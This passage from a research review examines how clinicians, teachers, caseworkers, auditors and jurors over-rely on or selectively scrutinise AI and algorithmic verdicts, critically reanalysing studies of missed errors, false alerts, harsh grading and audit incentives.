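Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching too soon because they saw no marks. They also think that readers sometimes noticed an abnormality but reinterpreted it as harmless because CAD hadn't marked it. Those readers searched as hard as ever, but they used CAD to help judge what they had found, which it wasn't designed for. This habit would explain why readers with CAD recalled only 6% of the healthy patients with unmarked mammograms, compared with 12% for readers without it.

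The CAD experiment focused on misses, while *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested both misses and false alerts. The researchers gave 120 senior medical students nine scenarios, each with a patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the prescribing system gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. In others, it missed that medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. In the rest, the students knew the system wasn't checking for errors. They could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them to double-check alerts against it.

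Students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without support and in 77.8% when the system failed to warn them. They withheld the safe medicine in 7.4% of scenarios without support and in 64.3% when the system wrongly warned them about it. False alerts raised the error rate by 57 percentage points, and missing alerts by 29.

This is not clear evidence that flags mislead people more, because the starting points were very different. Without support, students already missed about half of the dangerous medicines, so there were fewer right decisions for the missing alert to change. The missing alert reduced the number of right decisions by 56% and the false alert by 61%, so the proportional damage was nearly equal.

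The missing alert wasn't purely a signal that nothing was wrong, either, because the false alert appeared in the same scenario. A student who had just dealt with the false alert might well have thought that the system had found the only problem. Withholding a medicine may also have felt like the cautious choice, which would make a false alert easier to obey.

### Silence and a printed "normal"

CAD and prescribing-alert systems display nothing when they find no problem, while many newer systems print a verdict on every case. This difference could matter because a reviewer may treat a missing alert as no advice, but can hardly treat the words "cancer absent" that way.

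Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this with 152 people from a university research panel, who searched mammograms for cancers that the researchers had inserted into one image in ten. In two experiments, the program displayed a message only when it indicated a cancer. In the other two, it also displayed "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" on the remaining images. The program missed a third of the cancers.

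The researchers compared how many cancers people missed when the program flagged them and when it didn't. The difference was larger when the program also marked the remaining images as clear, and people missed more cancers overall. The all-clear messages didn't reduce false alarms. People missed the fewest cancers when the program displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest.

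One of the four experiments had the opposite result. When the program labeled suspicious images "Cancer Likely" and showed no message on the others, people missed more of the cancers it had flagged than of those it hadn't. Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain this result, which accounts for part of the apparent advantage of showing no message. The experiments also had no condition without the program, so they can show that no message did less harm than a printed all-clear, but not how much harm either did. Still, they give some reason to expect stronger effects from systems that print "normal" than from older software that left a mammogram unmarked.

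### Twelve wrong results on chest radiographs

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used printed AI verdicts with planted false positives and false negatives. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

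The radiologists read the images without AI in the first session. In the other three, "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read the result aloud. The radiologists believed they were testing several AI programs, but a member of the research team had chosen all the results. Twelve were wrong: "Normal" on 4 images with cancer and "Abnormal" on 8 without. The same 12 were wrong in all three sessions, and only the presentation changed. Depending on the session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would or wouldn't stay on file. In the last session, the results stayed on file and a box outlined the suspicious region on every image labelled "Abnormal".

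One radiologist partly saw through the cover story, so the researchers analysed the other five. The table gives their error rates on the 12 images with wrong AI results.

| Session | Cancers missed (AI result "Normal") | Needless follow-ups (AI result "Abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

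Wrong AI results clearly led these radiologists into errors they wouldn't have made alone. Whether wrong all-clears or wrong flags look more dangerous in the table depends on the measure. All-clears look worse by relative increase, since misses rose to between 8 and 12 times their original rate and needless follow-ups to about 1.6 times theirs. The two look similar in percentage points, with misses up 18 to 30 points and needless follow-ups up 29 to 35. Flags look worse by the share of otherwise correct decisions that became errors, which was 60% to 71% for wrong flags and 18% to 31% for wrong all-clears.

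The miss rates also rest on very few readings. Five radiologists each read four images per session, for a total of 20 readings, so the rise from 2.7% to 33.0% amounts to about six extra misses. The 95% confidence interval for the original 2.7% runs from 0.4% to 16.0%, which makes the twelvefold increase especially unreliable.

A larger difficulty is that the wrong "Normal" verdicts nearly always contradicted what the radiologists would have concluded alone, while the wrong "Abnormal" verdicts often agreed with it. Working alone, the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers, but they wanted follow-up for about half of the eight healthy patients. A radiologist who dismissed a cancer she would otherwise have caught was therefore persuaded to change her judgment, not just careless about an answer she already favoured. The experiment shows that all-clears can overturn good judgments,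 but it can't show whether they are more persuasive than flags when both contradict the reviewer, or when both agree with her.

The changes in presentation had modest effects. When the radiologists believed the AI results would be deleted, they ordered somewhat fewer needless follow-ups (80.5% instead of 86.0%). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its result is on record. Misses also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

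Misses fell more in the session with boxes, from 33.0% to 20.7%. This seems odd because the images with missed cancers had no box. The researchers think the boxes on flagged images saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for images labelled "Normal", but they didn't measure attention in any session. If they are right, boxes would be a promising way to improve the checking of all-clears. However, the session with boxes always came last. By then the radiologists had read the same 90 images three times and may have remembered some of them or grown more suspicious of AI.

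### Fetal scans and fragile bones

Later studies with real AI systems test people on errors the software actually makes. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found 13 that separated correct from incorrect advice. To compare all-clears with flags, researchers must also separate misses from false alarms, which two recent imaging studies allow.

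In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) tested software made by Sonio, where several of them work. Thirteen American physicians examined 750 fetal ultrasound images twice, once alone and once with the software, which labeled each abnormality it could detect in that view "Suspected" or "Not Suspected". A third of the images showed an abnormality. With the software, physicians detected 88.5% of abnormalities, compared with 54.2% alone, and raised fewer false alarms.

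Physicians followed the software in 70% of cases when it missed an abnormality and in 76% when it raised a false alarm. These figures don't suggest that physicians are especially likely to accept an all-clear, but the article's numbers aren't fully consistent. It gives the share of false alarms that physicians rejected as 30%, 24% and 23% in different places, and only 24% matches the 76% who followed them. Misses and false alarms also make up only 90% of the software's errors. The article doesn't explain the other 10%, which may be cases where the software reported that it couldn't analyse the image.

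Even if the 70% and 76% are right, they measure how often physicians agreed with the software, not how much it influenced them. Physicians working alone missed about 46% of all abnormalities, so they would have missed many of the ones the software missed even without its all-clear. They raised false alarms on only about 19% of normal findings. The rise from 19% to 76% is much larger than the rise from 46% to 70%, which suggests that the software's flags influenced physicians more than its all-clears did. The comparison is rough because the images the software got wrong may also have been harder than average for people.

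The other study points the opposite way. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists to find fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bone disease. The radiologists read the images first without AI and then, at least eight weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that drew boxes around likely fractures.

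In 76 instances, the AI was wrong while at least five of the seven radiologists were right, and 52 of these were fractures that the AI had missed. The count uses the radiologists' first readings, made before they had seen any AI output. It therefore shows that the tool missed many fractures that specialists could see, but not how well radiologists overrule a wrong all-clear.

The changes radiologists made after seeing the AI output are more informative. The tool marked nothing on 29 images that did contain a fracture and marked a fracture on 31 images that didn't, so the chances to be misled were about equal in each direction. On average, each radiologist wrongly withdrew a fracture call on 4.9 of the images the AI had cleared and wrongly added one on 1.6 of the images it had flagged. The gap was wider for individual fractures, where each radiologist wrongly dropped about 16 in line with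 the AI and wrongly added 1.6.

Some of these withdrawals would have happened anyway, since people change their minds on a second reading. Radiologists also wrongly withdrew fracture calls on an average of 3.6 of the 119 images where the AI had correctly marked a fracture, a rate of about 3%. The rate was 17% on the 29 images that the AI had wrongly cleared. This difference is fairly good evidence that the all-clears led to some of the withdrawals.

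The AI's all-clears mostly helped. When radiologists withdrew a fracture call to agree with the AI, they were right about four times for each time they were wrong, and the share of images they classified correctly rose from 84.6% to 91.6%. These specialists tended to report too many fractures, perhaps because missing one in a child with fragile bones seemed worse than a false alarm. That left them with doubtful fracture calls that they could drop after an all-clear. The fetal ultrasound readers tended to miss abnormalities instead, which left more room for flags to change their answers. Whether people tend to over-report or miss problems on their own may matter more than any general preference for good news.

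### How long radiologists look

Reading time is a closer measure of scrutiny than error rates. In the German screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those the AI left unclassified, and 99 seconds for "safety net" examinations, in which the AI prompts a second look after a radiologist has judged a highly suspicious mammogram to be normal.

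These differences are large, but the AI tags examinations as normal because they look unremarkable, and radiologists would presumably read such mammograms faster even without the tag. The researchers could not time radiologists who worked without AI. The 99 seconds may likewise reflect the difficulty of the images, the time it takes to reconsider a decision, and the effect of a contradicting flag.

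A study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), timed radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they saved an average of 18.0 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11.1 seconds on those with cancer. Junior residents saved the most, dropping from 66.7 to 43.4 seconds on mammograms without cancer. AI output is usually reassuring when there is no cancer, so this fits the idea that people check all-clears more quickly. But the study grouped the mammograms by whether the patient had cancer, not by what the AI reported. Reading a healthy patient's mammogram a few seconds faster does her no harm. The danger is in mammograms with cancer that the AI has cleared, and the study's average for patients with cancer doesn't isolate these because it also includes the many whose tumours the AI found.

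## Harsh, lenient and stereotype-matching verdicts

On a mammogram, the reassuring verdict is also the lenient one, because it spares the patient further tests. But studies of teachers, public decisions and child protection don't fit well with the idea that reviewers in every job check lenient verdicts least and so mostly miss errors that let people off too lightly. In some of these studies, reviewers were readier to accept a verdict that was bad for the person it concerned.

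### A wrong score from an AI or a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to regrade an exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. Each teacher saw one student's work with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly attributed the score to an AI grading system or to a human colleague.

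The score of 5 was always wrong. About half the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct part, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points away in either case.

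| Wrong score | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair grade if they thought it came from an AI. The paper's headline figure is a 22% larger gap, which is a difference of 0.30 points divided by a baseline of 1.38, after adjusting for the teachers' counties, subjects and personal characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. Since the researchers assigned the labels at random, both are reasonable estimates of the same effect, and the confidence interval runs from about 7% to 36%.

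When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two effects in a model combining both groups. However, a rough calculation from the separate intervals puts that difference at 0.41 points, with a range from about −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. The evidence for the label's effect on harsh scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that the effect differs for lenient ones.

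Teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the AI's score was too lenient (1.81 points) than when it was too harsh (1.58 points), and the order was the same for scores from a colleague. This may be because some teachers were reluctant to give any student a 2. Teachers did, however, correct harsh errors less when they came from an AI than when they came from a colleague.

The experiment measured teachers' willingness to overrule a score, which isn't quite the same as scrutiny. The list of correct and incorrect parts made the right grade nearly obvious, so teachers didn't have to investigate. A teacher who left a too-low grade unchanged might have skipped the list, or might have read it and decided that the one mistake was serious. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the task captures deference to a source and not the difficulty of finding errors in real schoolwork.

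Goulas and Megalokonomou's preregistration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes a comparison of AI and human labels with 600 participants. The public parts don't mention harsh and lenient errors, but other parts are hidden and may do so. The contrast between harsh and lenient errors would be more convincing if its direction was predicted in advance.

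### Whether teachers read harshness as competence

Goulas and colleagues propose that teachers take a harsh score as a sign that the AI is competent. They cite a precedent, Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), which studied how people perceive negative evaluators. If a strict grader seems more competent, a teacher would be more hesitant to overrule it.

To test this, the researchers asked teachers to rate the original grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and understanding, each on a scale from −5 to +5. They then estimated how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. For harsh scores, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.30 points, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 47%. (The two add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap.)

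The 0.218 is the change in the ability rating when the score comes from an AI, multiplied by the change in the grading gap as the ability rating rises. Goulas and colleagues interpret both changes as positive, meaning that teachers see the AI as more able and therefore leave more of its error in place. Yet they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient scores. In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou repeated that teachers rated the AI as less competent.

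If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the product can be positive only if the second number is also negative. That would mean teachers who rated the grader's ability lower left larger gaps, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics might conceivably change the sign of the first number, but the paper doesn't explain how its two statements can both be true.

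Harshness didn't seem to make the AI look better on the other ratings either. Teachers who saw a harsh score from the AI rated the AI about the same as teachers who saw a lenient one, but teachers rated the colleague lower when the colleague had been harsh. Across the AI and the colleague combined, the average ability rating was 0.67 for harsh graders and 1.03 for lenient ones.

So harshness seems to have damaged the colleague's reputation but not the AI's. A simpler explanation may be that a colleague who gives 5 out of 10 for work that is four-fifths correct looks careless or unkind, so a teacher feels free to correct the mark. She may expect software to be strict, perhaps because she imagines it applying a rule, so the same mark from an AI doesn't look like a mistake. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the ratings better than the idea that teachers admire a harsh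 AI.

Even this interpretation relies on ratings that teachers gave after choosing their grade. A teacher who has just let a student's low mark stand has a reason to describe the grader as competent. A better test would change what teachers know about the AI before they grade, for example by showing them its record of past errors. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), the same three researchers registered a follow-up trial on whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI grades from bad ones.

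The label's effect on harsh scores was largest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with postgraduate degrees (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). It was close to zero among older teachers and those less confident with technology. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, so it is too early to say that teachers who are comfortable with technology are worse at overruling it. On average, the teachers were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade and had doubts about whether it was ethical, but this general distrust doesn't appear to have protected students much.

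### Stereotypes and advice about Dutch teachers

The Greek experiment didn't vary who the student was. A reviewer may find a harsh verdict easier to believe about some people than others, and may accept it without much thought when it fits a stereotype they hold. Following algorithmic advice more when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes is called *selective adherence*.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about the employment of schoolteachers. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, so the researchers could see whether people gave it more weight when it came from an algorithm.

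In the first experiment, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this as no evidence of automation bias. But the test compared two sources, and people could fail to check either one. A participant who accepts every prediction without reading the other evidence would follow both equally.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, repeated the comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, despite plainly visible evidence against it, when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. This bias was similar whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so the algorithm didn't cause it, but the algorithm's apparent neutrality didn't prevent it either.

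In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants completed the same kind of task and showed no stereotype effect. They also followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human expert. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of fraud. The authority had used an algorithm to select applications for closer inspection. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an example of selective adherence. They suggest that it had made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination and algorithmic bias.

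That explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. Civil servants also differ from the general public in other ways, such as their training and experience in making decisions about people. They may also have guessed what the experiment was about and answered carefully, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how they act on an ordinary working day. Separating these explanations would require testing civil servants before the scandal or members of the public after it. The effect among citizens also comes from a single experiment and could be smaller than it first appeared.

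If the scandal did make the difference, expecting to answer for a decision might have a similar effect. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a test of this, with some participants randomly assigned to be held accountable for their decisions and others left as a comparison group.

Court records offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes Stevenson and Doleac's research on judges who depart from algorithmic sentencing advice. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures, and Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. The review suggests that bias against outsiders may be part of the reason. But judges have information that the algorithm lacks, some of which may be associated with race or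 employment, so the sentencing records can't show how much of the difference comes from prejudice.

A later hiring experiment gives a reason to doubt that stereotypes are the whole explanation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job applicants with AI recommendations that favoured particular racial groups. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants compared two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and an unqualified fifth candidate.

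Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. HR Dive reports that when the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices shifted to match, whichever group the AI favoured. When the recommendations were severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice. This looks more like automation bias than selective adherence, since people who followed advice only when it suited a stereotype should have resisted it when it contradicted the stereotype.

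The hiring participants had four qualified candidates and little reason to prefer any of them, so even a weak recommendation could sway their choice. But the Dutch participants had evidence that the prediction was wrong. Stereotypes may matter more when accepting advice means explaining away evidence against it, though neither experiment compared the two situations.

### Risk scores in child welfare meetings

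These experiments all recorded reviewers' decisions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, instead analysed what reviewers said to one another at work. They transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The teams had to decide whether to investigate each report or take no further action.

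The county had randomly assigned some teams to use a new risk tool. It used past child welfare and public benefits records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had a risk of less than 5%, and those who scored 20 had a risk of 35%. The tool didn't use the new report. Caseworkers were told to discuss the report and reach a view, then look at the score and take it into account.

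When the score matched their view, teams acknowledged it and moved on. One caseworker remarked that a low score "sounds about right", and teams described their work as done. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning a score that agreed with the team. This is some of the most direct evidence that agreement ends the discussion, because it comes from professionals deciding real cases.

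Caseworkers found middling scores unhelpful. They called an 8 uninformative and a 12 "very neutral", and one described middling scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which teams could have used to set a threshold for investigating, but they discussed only the score. Their impatience is understandable, since they had to choose between two options and the risk varied only moderately across the middle of the scale. But a middling score can still be informative when a team strongly believes that a child is in great danger, because it supports that belief less than a high score would.

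Caseworkers talked most about scores that surprised them. They suggested that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or missed something in the new report. In one case with a score of 19, the team decided against investigating, and a caseworker argued that the score was inflated because it didn't account for details of how the parents were raising the child. Many of these objections were sound, because the tool couldn't take the latest events into account. But it had the same limitation when its score matched the team's view, and nobody brought it up then. Edwards and Smith described much the same one-sided scrutiny of arguments.

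Caseworkers also directed most of the extra scrutiny at the tool, looking for reasons the score might be wrong and seldom rechecking the family's case for their own mistakes. A contradicting verdict can therefore prompt a lot of discussion without making reviewers more likely to catch their own errors. Teams changed only two decisions after seeing the score, and both scores were high. After a score of 16, a team that had planned to take no action reconsidered some cuts on a child that could have been an injury or just scratches. After a score of 20, a team that had planned to dismiss a report of sexual abuse contacted the colleagues who were already assessing the family.

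Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between the scores and the decisions, which they take as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. They don't discuss the possibility that, if decisions and scores were nearly unrelated, many of the scores that caseworkers welcomed as support would have matched their decisions by chance. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate association, and the score predicted removal from home over two years, not whether the latest report needed an investigation.

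The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. Child protection workers don't ignore scores as a general rule. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a field trial with hundreds of social workers and found that human oversight of an algorithm made decisions more efficient and more equitable. Caseworkers who sometimes set a score aside may be adding information that the algorithm lacks. The problem in Douglas County was that caseworkers looked for reasons to set a score aside only when it was unwelcome.

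### What reviewers expect a sound verdict to look like

The teachers, the Dutch citizens and the caseworkers favored different kinds of verdicts, but each group may have had an idea of what a believable verdict for the task would be. Teachers may have expected a machine to mark strictly. Some Dutch participants found a prediction of failure more credible when it was about a minority teacher. Caseworkers expected a useful score to be very high or very low, and expected a family with a long record to score high. The same explanation fits the Dutch police officers who trusted recommendations more when they matched their professional judgment.

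This expectation is about the source of the verdict, whereas a verdict is confirming when it matches what someone expects about the case. A teacher who has just read that four of five parts are correct has good reason to think the work deserves an 8, so a 5 contradicts her. She may still correct only part of the error, because a 5 is the kind of mark she would expect from a strict machine. Her expectation about the machine can therefore weaken her checking even when her own judgment of the work is right.

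This account can explain almost any result after the fact. If teachers had deferred to the AI's lenient scores, one could have said that they expect software to be generous. The account can be tested only if researchers ask reviewers what they expect before showing them the verdict, or deliberately change that expectation. For example, if researchers told half the teachers that a grading program tends to be generous, those teachers should be more tolerant of its lenient errors and quicker to correct its harsh ones than the other half.

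The caseworkers came closest to providing such a record, because they sometimes guessed the score aloud before looking. But they were guessing what the tool would produce, which could differ from their own view of the child's safety. A study that recorded both, and timed how long the team spent on the case, could distinguish a score they didn't expect from the tool from one that contradicted their own judgment of the family.

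## Auditors, juries and what reviewers are blamed for

Teachers and caseworkers may find some verdicts easier to believe than others, but nobody pays them to reach a particular one. Auditors are in a harder position because the company they audit pays their firm, and its managers want the firm to accept their figures. Many of those figures are estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on loans that customers don't repay, and nobody knows the right answer when the accounts are due.

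Auditors can compare management's estimate with one from their own firm, produced by a human specialist or, increasingly, by an AI system. If the AI's estimate is less favourable than management's, the client won't welcome it, but it contradicts what the auditor expected only if the auditor had already concluded that the client was right.

### A warning about a bank's loans

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, studied whether auditors act on such a flag less when it comes from an AI. The conference version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with 170 auditors from the four largest firms, with an average of about four years' experience. They played the role of the auditor in charge of auditing a fictitious bank. Their firm's estimate implied that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans and so overstated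 its earnings by $28 million. The auditors could see that the bank had used only the two most aggressive of the three property price indices their firm had consulted, which was a likely reason for the difference. The bank's managers said they were confident in their method and would rather not adjust anything.

Some auditors read that their firm's estimate came from human specialists, and others read that it came from an AI system. The researchers described the accuracy and reliability of both in the same words. They also varied the bank's method, which either applied detailed market data uniformly or left more to loan officers' judgment. The auditors then proposed an adjustment.

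| Source of the audit firm's estimate | Average adjustment, uniform method | Average adjustment, method based on judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.8 million | $22.1 million |
| AI system | $11.2 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked orderly, auditors asked for 71% of the disputed amount if people had produced the warning and 40% if an AI had. When the method relied more on judgment, the source of the warning made no significant difference. Auditors rated the orderly method as better evidence whether people or an AI had contradicted it, but this higher rating led to smaller adjustments only when an AI had.

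The claim that the AI's disadvantage depends on the bank's method is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 auditors for giving wrong answers about who had produced the firm's estimate or how the bank had reached its own. With all 199 included, this dependence was no longer statistically significant, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the auditors had ever worked with AI on an audit, so people who now use it every week may react differently.

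The size of an adjustment also shows how far auditors acted on the warning, not how thoroughly they checked it. More importantly for confirming verdicts, the AI never supported the bank. Auditors who simply distrust AI should also give its support little weight and keep checking an estimate it has confirmed, while those who discount it because it causes trouble with the client should welcome its support and stop checking. Both kinds of auditor would have proposed small adjustments in this experiment, so the results can't distinguish between them.

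A more recent experiment leaves the same question open. Auditors wrote about either their weakest or their strongest professional skills, then assessed a client's discount rate, which converts future income into a value today (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). A valuation specialist always advised them that the rate was aggressive, and the advice varied only in how much the specialist had relied on AI. According to the Gies College of Business (2026), auditors who feel that their AI skills are inadequate give less weight to good AI-based advice to defend themselves against that feeling. If so, some of the resistance to AI has little to do with pleasing the client, and auditors might also resist an AI that agreed with the client.

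The resistance can also change. In another experiment, by Commerford and Jenny Ulla, how a firm described its algorithm's ability to adapt affected how much people trusted and relied on it (Gies College of Business, 2025). Emory Business reports an experiment in which client managers were willing to accept auditors' proposed adjustments, even though this went against their interest in optimistic figures.

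### Investigating and finding nothing

Older audit research is closer to the case where a tool supports the client. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (2004) builds on evidence that auditors sometimes relied too heavily on weak support for a clean opinion. Analytical procedures compare a client's figure with the figure expected from other data. The researchers tested whether a favourable result could make auditors over-rely on a weak procedure, partly because they pay too little attention to its precision.

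A sophisticated tool may add to this problem, depending on what auditors think their supervisor will reward. In an experiment described in Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, some auditors learned that their supervisor thought staff had been too sensitive to signs that an asset had lost value. With a more sophisticated tool, these auditors expected a better evaluation for reaching the conclusion the client preferred. When the supervisor instead worried that staff had been missing misstatements, the tool's sophistication made no difference to auditors' judgments.

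Audit supervisors tend to reward staff for finding misstatements. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked supervisors to evaluate a staff member who had investigated a suspicious issue. The staff member did the same work in every version, and only the result differed. Supervisors gave lower ratings when the investigation was appropriate but found no misstatement. IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, notes that this *outcome effect* appeared even when the staff member had kept the supervisor informed and the supervisor had approved the investigation.

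*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* found the same penalty. The researchers suggest that budgets may be part of the cause, since extra testing usually takes more hours than planned. A supervisor can easily excuse an overrun that uncovered an error in the accounts, but when the extra testing found nothing, the supervisor sees only the overrun.

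Rewarding what researchers call *costly scepticism*, meaning an investigation that was justified and expensive but found no misstatement, may not solve this problem. NC State University (2021) reports three experiments in which such rewards could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks that contained warning signs. The researchers think auditors saw the reward as an unexpected gain and then avoided risk to protect it. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper on the same research, adds that auditors didn't find the reward credible because supervisors don't usually give one.

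Consistent support from supervisors seems to help. In the third experiment, the researchers told about half of 71 accounting students that their supervisor always supported costly scepticism, and those students became more likely to identify and investigate warning signs. But the students had no career at the firm to protect. NC State University also describes a survey of audit supervisors in which those who were sceptical by nature, especially those inclined to suspend judgment, gave better evaluations to appropriate but fruitless investigations. An auditor's willingness to check may therefore depend on who supervises her.

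These studies of evaluation concern ordinary audit work, but AI would probably make the problem worse. When an AI contradicts the client's figure, an auditor can cite the conflict to justify extra hours, and she is more likely to find something. When a reasonably accurate AI supports the figure, she has less justification for looking further and will more often find nothing. The outcome effect then discourages her from checking the confirmed figure, even if she has no preference for the client's answer.

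Reviewers can leave flags unchecked for similar reasons. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment with 173 participants on data-analysis tools, which auditors often build for one client and pass on to their successors. Auditors followed up fewer of the warning signs from inherited tools than from tools they had helped develop. False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds, only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and a third said the extra time spent on them outweighed the system's benefits.

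In the same survey, 51% of the radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, and 3% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The survey recorded their opinions about trust, not what they did, but the answers suggest that many of them saw a conflicting flag as probably another false alarm to clear.

### What the standards ask for

Auditing standards require more even-handed work than these incentives encourage. The international standard on estimates, ISA 540 (Revised), requires auditors to seek evidence without favouring what supports management's figure. In the United States, according to the Journal of Accountancy, American Institute of CPAs standards treat management's explanations as important evidence, but not normally enough on their own to show that the accounts are free of material misstatement. Auditors must corroborate them,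 for instance by comparing them with other evidence and what they already know about the company.

Corroboration alone can still be one-sided, because an auditor who looks only for supporting evidence will often find some. A matching AI estimate provides that support quickly, but it adds little if the AI used the same optimistic property prices as the bank, and the auditor would have to examine the AI's inputs to find out. The international requirement addresses this problem more directly because it covers how auditors look for evidence as well as whether they have any.

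Regulators can also criticise poor work when no misstatement has been found, which supervisors who judge by results are unlikely to do. Inspectors from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, check a selection of finished audits for cases where the firm didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion. The rate of such deficiencies at Ernst & Young fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, according to *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026), and the firm attributes much of the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI. But the firm isn't a neutral judge of its own spending, and it changed several things at once. Better inspection results also don't show whether its auditors question an AI that agrees with the client.

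Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, found that incentives influenced auditors' judgments less when the auditors focused on the process of the task and what made it worthwhile in itself.

### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

Jurors, like audit supervisors, judge a decision knowing how it turned out. Michael Bernstein, who led the chest radiograph experiment with planted AI errors, has also studied how jurors might judge a radiologist who misses something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public considered two hypothetical lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

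| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
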